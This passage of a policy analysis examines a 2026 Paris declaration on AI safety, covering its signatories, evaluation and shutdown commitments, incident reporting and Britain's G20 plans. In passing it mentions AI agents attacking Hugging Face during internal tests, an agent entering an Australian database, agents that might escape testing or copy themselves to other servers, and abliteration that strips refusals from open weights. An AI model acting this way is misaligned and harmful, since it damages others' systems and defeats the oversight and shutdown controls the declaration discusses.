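It is unclear whether Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain also signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, includes them in its list. They could be late endorsements, since the declaration is open to new ones. But the Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI and all four civil society groups, so it isn't simply a newer version of the Canadian one. Stanciuc also still counted six countries that evening. The British Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France*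 (2026) mentions that Burnham joined the discussion and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise, but it doesn't mention a signature.

### A common framework for evaluation

Governments, researchers and developers jointly promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

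The signatories were less definite about what the repository would contain, saying it "could" hold testing tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). They also recognised that the existing network of testing institutes could help make results comparable, but gave the network no task or money.

A standard format would help because results from different testers are hard to compare. If OpenAI and Anthropic reported how far their models got in the same simulated attack under the same limits, a government without its own testers could compare the models.

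However, the signatories didn't settle who would design the format, run the repository or decide which findings are sensitive. If developers decided which of their own findings were sensitive, they could withhold an embarrassing result by arguing that criminals might learn from it. That would sometimes be true, but outsiders would have trouble telling when.

The published texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the areas where the signatories urgently want results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Ottawa may have published an earlier draft, but verification matters because a promise to report on one's own models is worth much more if somebody else can check the report.

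### Accountability and shutdown mechanisms

The developers made their most specific promises under the second commitment, on accountability. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also install fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, and work on a governance structure with independent oversight.

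The shutdown promise fills a gap in the September Call, because it also covers internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the developers promised only to have a shutdown mechanism, and named no event that would oblige them to use it. The words "within their control" also exclude some of the worst cases, such as an agent that has copied itself to someone else's server or a model whose weights have leaked. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers within hours, but stopping an agent that had already escaped would be much harder.

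The commitment to independent testing has more conditions. Developers will support testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way that fits existing practices and arrangements, so a developer could decide that a particular test was not appropriate. The reference to existing arrangements may matter even more to foreign governments, because a company could argue that these include its agreements with Washington. If the White House again asked developers to keep new models from British testers, as it did in September, they could probably comply without breaking their Paris commitment.

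Companies that publish their models' weights face a separate problem called abliteration, in which someone edits the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. The developers acknowledged that this risk is important to address, but didn't say how they would address it.

In the declaration's broadest promise, all the signatories committed to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on each country's standards. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, developers must already follow the EU's AI Act. Canada has no binding standard for frontier models, so a developer there has very little to comply with.

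The word "recognised" may allow Ottawa to recognise the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice instead of writing its own standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere have all signed the Code, so it would be awkward for them to refuse the same terms in Canada. Recognition would give the Paris promise some content, but it wouldn't create a binding duty without a Canadian law.

Governments promised less here than developers did. They only recognised that laws need to make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. They wanted such laws to protect the people affected and give AI companies "legal certainty".

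### Warnings and whistleblowers

Some press reports connect shutdowns, which belong to the second commitment, with the third. Josh Scott of BetaKit, for instance, writes that companies agreed to shut down their systems "to prevent cascading systemic risks". In the declaration, that phrase describes the purpose of rapid alert systems, which are part of the third commitment, on sharing information.

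The firmest promise under the third commitment is that governments will offer secure and confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. The EU's AI Office already has such a channel. Canada could open one too, but it has little power to stop an American company from firing an American who used it.

All the signatories committed in general terms to incident reporting and early warning. On the details, they only recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way, sharing timely information between companies and governments, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The last point is weaker than the September Call, whose signatories wanted UN members to explore creating an institution.

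The Paris wording is broader in one useful respect, because it covers early signs of serious harm as well as incidents. If an agent tried to leave its testing environment and failed, the developer would have something to report, and other developers could check whether their own agents behaved similarly. But the wording sets no deadline for sharing this information, so Australia could still find out months late that an agent had entered one of its databases, as it did this year.

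### What each side gains

The companies gain a part in writing the rules. The declaration's first point of consensus is the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", and a developer that sells in dozens of countries would clearly benefit from passing one set of tests instead of dozens. The promises also require fairly little of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks and let outside institutes test some models before release, so they can keep much of what they promised by continuing what they do now.

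They may also be sincere. In September, Amodei told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. A company that believes this but doesn't want to lose customers to a less careful competitor has good reason to want everyone to make the same promises. Those promises protect it only partly when several of its largest competitors don't sign.

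The declaration appeals to governments because it gave them promises from companies they can't license. Norway can't order OpenAI to install a shutdown mechanism in California, but it obtained OpenAI's promise to install one even though the US government didn't sign. The declaration also gives journalists and legislators something specific to ask OpenAI about after the next incident.

Governments risk treating the declaration as a substitute for law. A minister who has publicly praised a developer's commitments may find it harder to propose fines for breaking them. Canada and Norway need laws more than further statements of shared concern.

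### Why fewer countries signed than in September

Five of the six governments on the Canadian list had signed the September Call. The sixth, France, was not among the original signatories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The other fifteen countries that signed in September and the European Commission are on neither the Canadian nor the Dutch list.

| State | On which Paris list | Signed the September Call at its launch | Has its own seat in the testing network |
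|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Both | Yes | No |
| Canada | Both | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | Both | Yes | No |
| France | Both | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | Both | Yes | No |
| Norway | Both | Yes | No |
| Britain | Dutch only | No | Yes |
| Japan | Dutch only | No | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | Dutch only | No | No |

The group's weight depends more on which countries sign than on how many. On IMF figures for 2025, the six produce about 7 percent of the world's output, compared with 15 percent for the twenty September countries. Adding the three on the Dutch list would bring the Paris group to nearly 14 percent, with Japan and Britain accounting for almost all of the increase. Britain's signature would matter much more than most because it would also bring the most experienced government testers outside the United States.

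Some of the difference probably comes from how the two texts came about. Støre had been phoning foreign leaders for at least a week before his Call appeared. The Paris signatories refer to "today's discussions", which suggests they finished the wording around the time of the meeting. Absent governments may therefore have had little time to approve it. The meeting also had only about fifty participants, many of them company heads and researchers, which limited how many governments could attend.

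The content of the Paris Call may have deterred other governments. The September statement mostly asked companies and UN members to act, but in Paris the signatories made commitments themselves, including to publish evaluations that many of them have no staff to carry out. This can't be the whole explanation, because Bahrain signed while Singapore and Australia, which have worked on testing for years, did not.

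Earlier summits suggest that general texts attract more support. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 29 signatories to the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration and only 11 to the 2024 Seoul declaration. The very short declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit, largely about making AI accessible, drew more signatories than either. China signed it, but Britain refused, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

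The European Commission may have had its own reason not to sign. Its AI Office had been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic since October about the summer's incidents, and a regulator might not want to sign a joint declaration with companies it was investigating. EU member states could sign more easily because they don't run the AI Office.

### The missing developers and great powers

Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes Amazon, xAI or any Chinese developer. Google's absence is the most puzzling, since it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is more detailed and demanding. Hassabis had also called for a coalition on AI only five months earlier, though he wanted the United States to lead it. Meta has been more consistent, since it did not sign the EU's Code either.

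These gaps make the proposed repository less useful. A country that wanted to compare the leading models would find nothing from Google unless Google chose to publish its results in the same format. A warning system would also be less useful, because companies outside it could learn of a new weakness too late or fail to report one.

The American refusal is easier to understand because the White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reported in October. The administration still sent Bessent to the meeting, which suggests that it wanted to know what American companies were promising foreign governments, and perhaps to influence those promises.

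### CeSIA's objection

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works to prevent major risks from AI, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc adds that it contains no shared limits on risk, since the signatories never say how dangerous a model would have to be before its developer had to stop.

CeSIA has made similar complaints before. After the New Delhi summit in February 2026, attended by official delegations from more than 80 countries, it published *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The title refers to the seven pillars, or "chakras", of the final declaration, none of which imposed any constraint. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, helped announce a campaign for international red lines in September 2025. According to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech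 Impunity* (2025), more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI leaders wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. Less than two months before that deadline, the Paris signatories did not agree on any red lines.

CeSIA is right about enforcement, since the declaration has no penalties, no inspectors and no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks its commitments. Josh Scott also notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce them. The parts that overlap with the EU's AI Act are enforceable in Europe, but only because of the Act.

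Macron argued for the declaration in a post that day, saying that all the participants had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, better sharing of warnings, and more responsibility for developers. LawZero and SaferAI, which work on reducing AI risk, both signed, so at least some specialists thought the agreement was worth having without a means of enforcement. A red line also requires a reliable test for whether someone has crossed it, which common evaluation methods could provide.

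This is a reasonable argument for starting with evaluation, but a less convincing one for leaving out dates. The signatories could have promised a draft framework by mid-2027, for example, without agreeing on any limit to what developers may build. A deadline would have made it much easier to tell a slow start from a failure.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain has an informal deadline because it will host the G20 leaders in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that Britain would work towards common global principles and standards that provided the necessary "transparency and access", according to B.T.'s Danish-language report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK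 G20 presidency* (2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker.

By the end of November 2026, the plan had been named the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted some version of all three in Paris, so British negotiators could use the Paris text as a starting point.

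Getting the great powers to agree is difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes a compact with four principles that has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. It also mentions internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which fits the G20 badly because the G20 works by consensus. If consensus failed, Burnham could offer the compact to whichever countries wanted it. The Paris signatories would be obvious candidates, and the result would look a lot like the middle-power coalition discussed in Ottawa.

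Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Solomon has similarly said that Canada won't adopt comprehensive regulation alone. But the Paris signatories left national authorities to establish or recognise the standards that developers must follow. If Britain and Canada both wait for an international agreement that refers developers back to national standards, developers will face no new requirements from either country.
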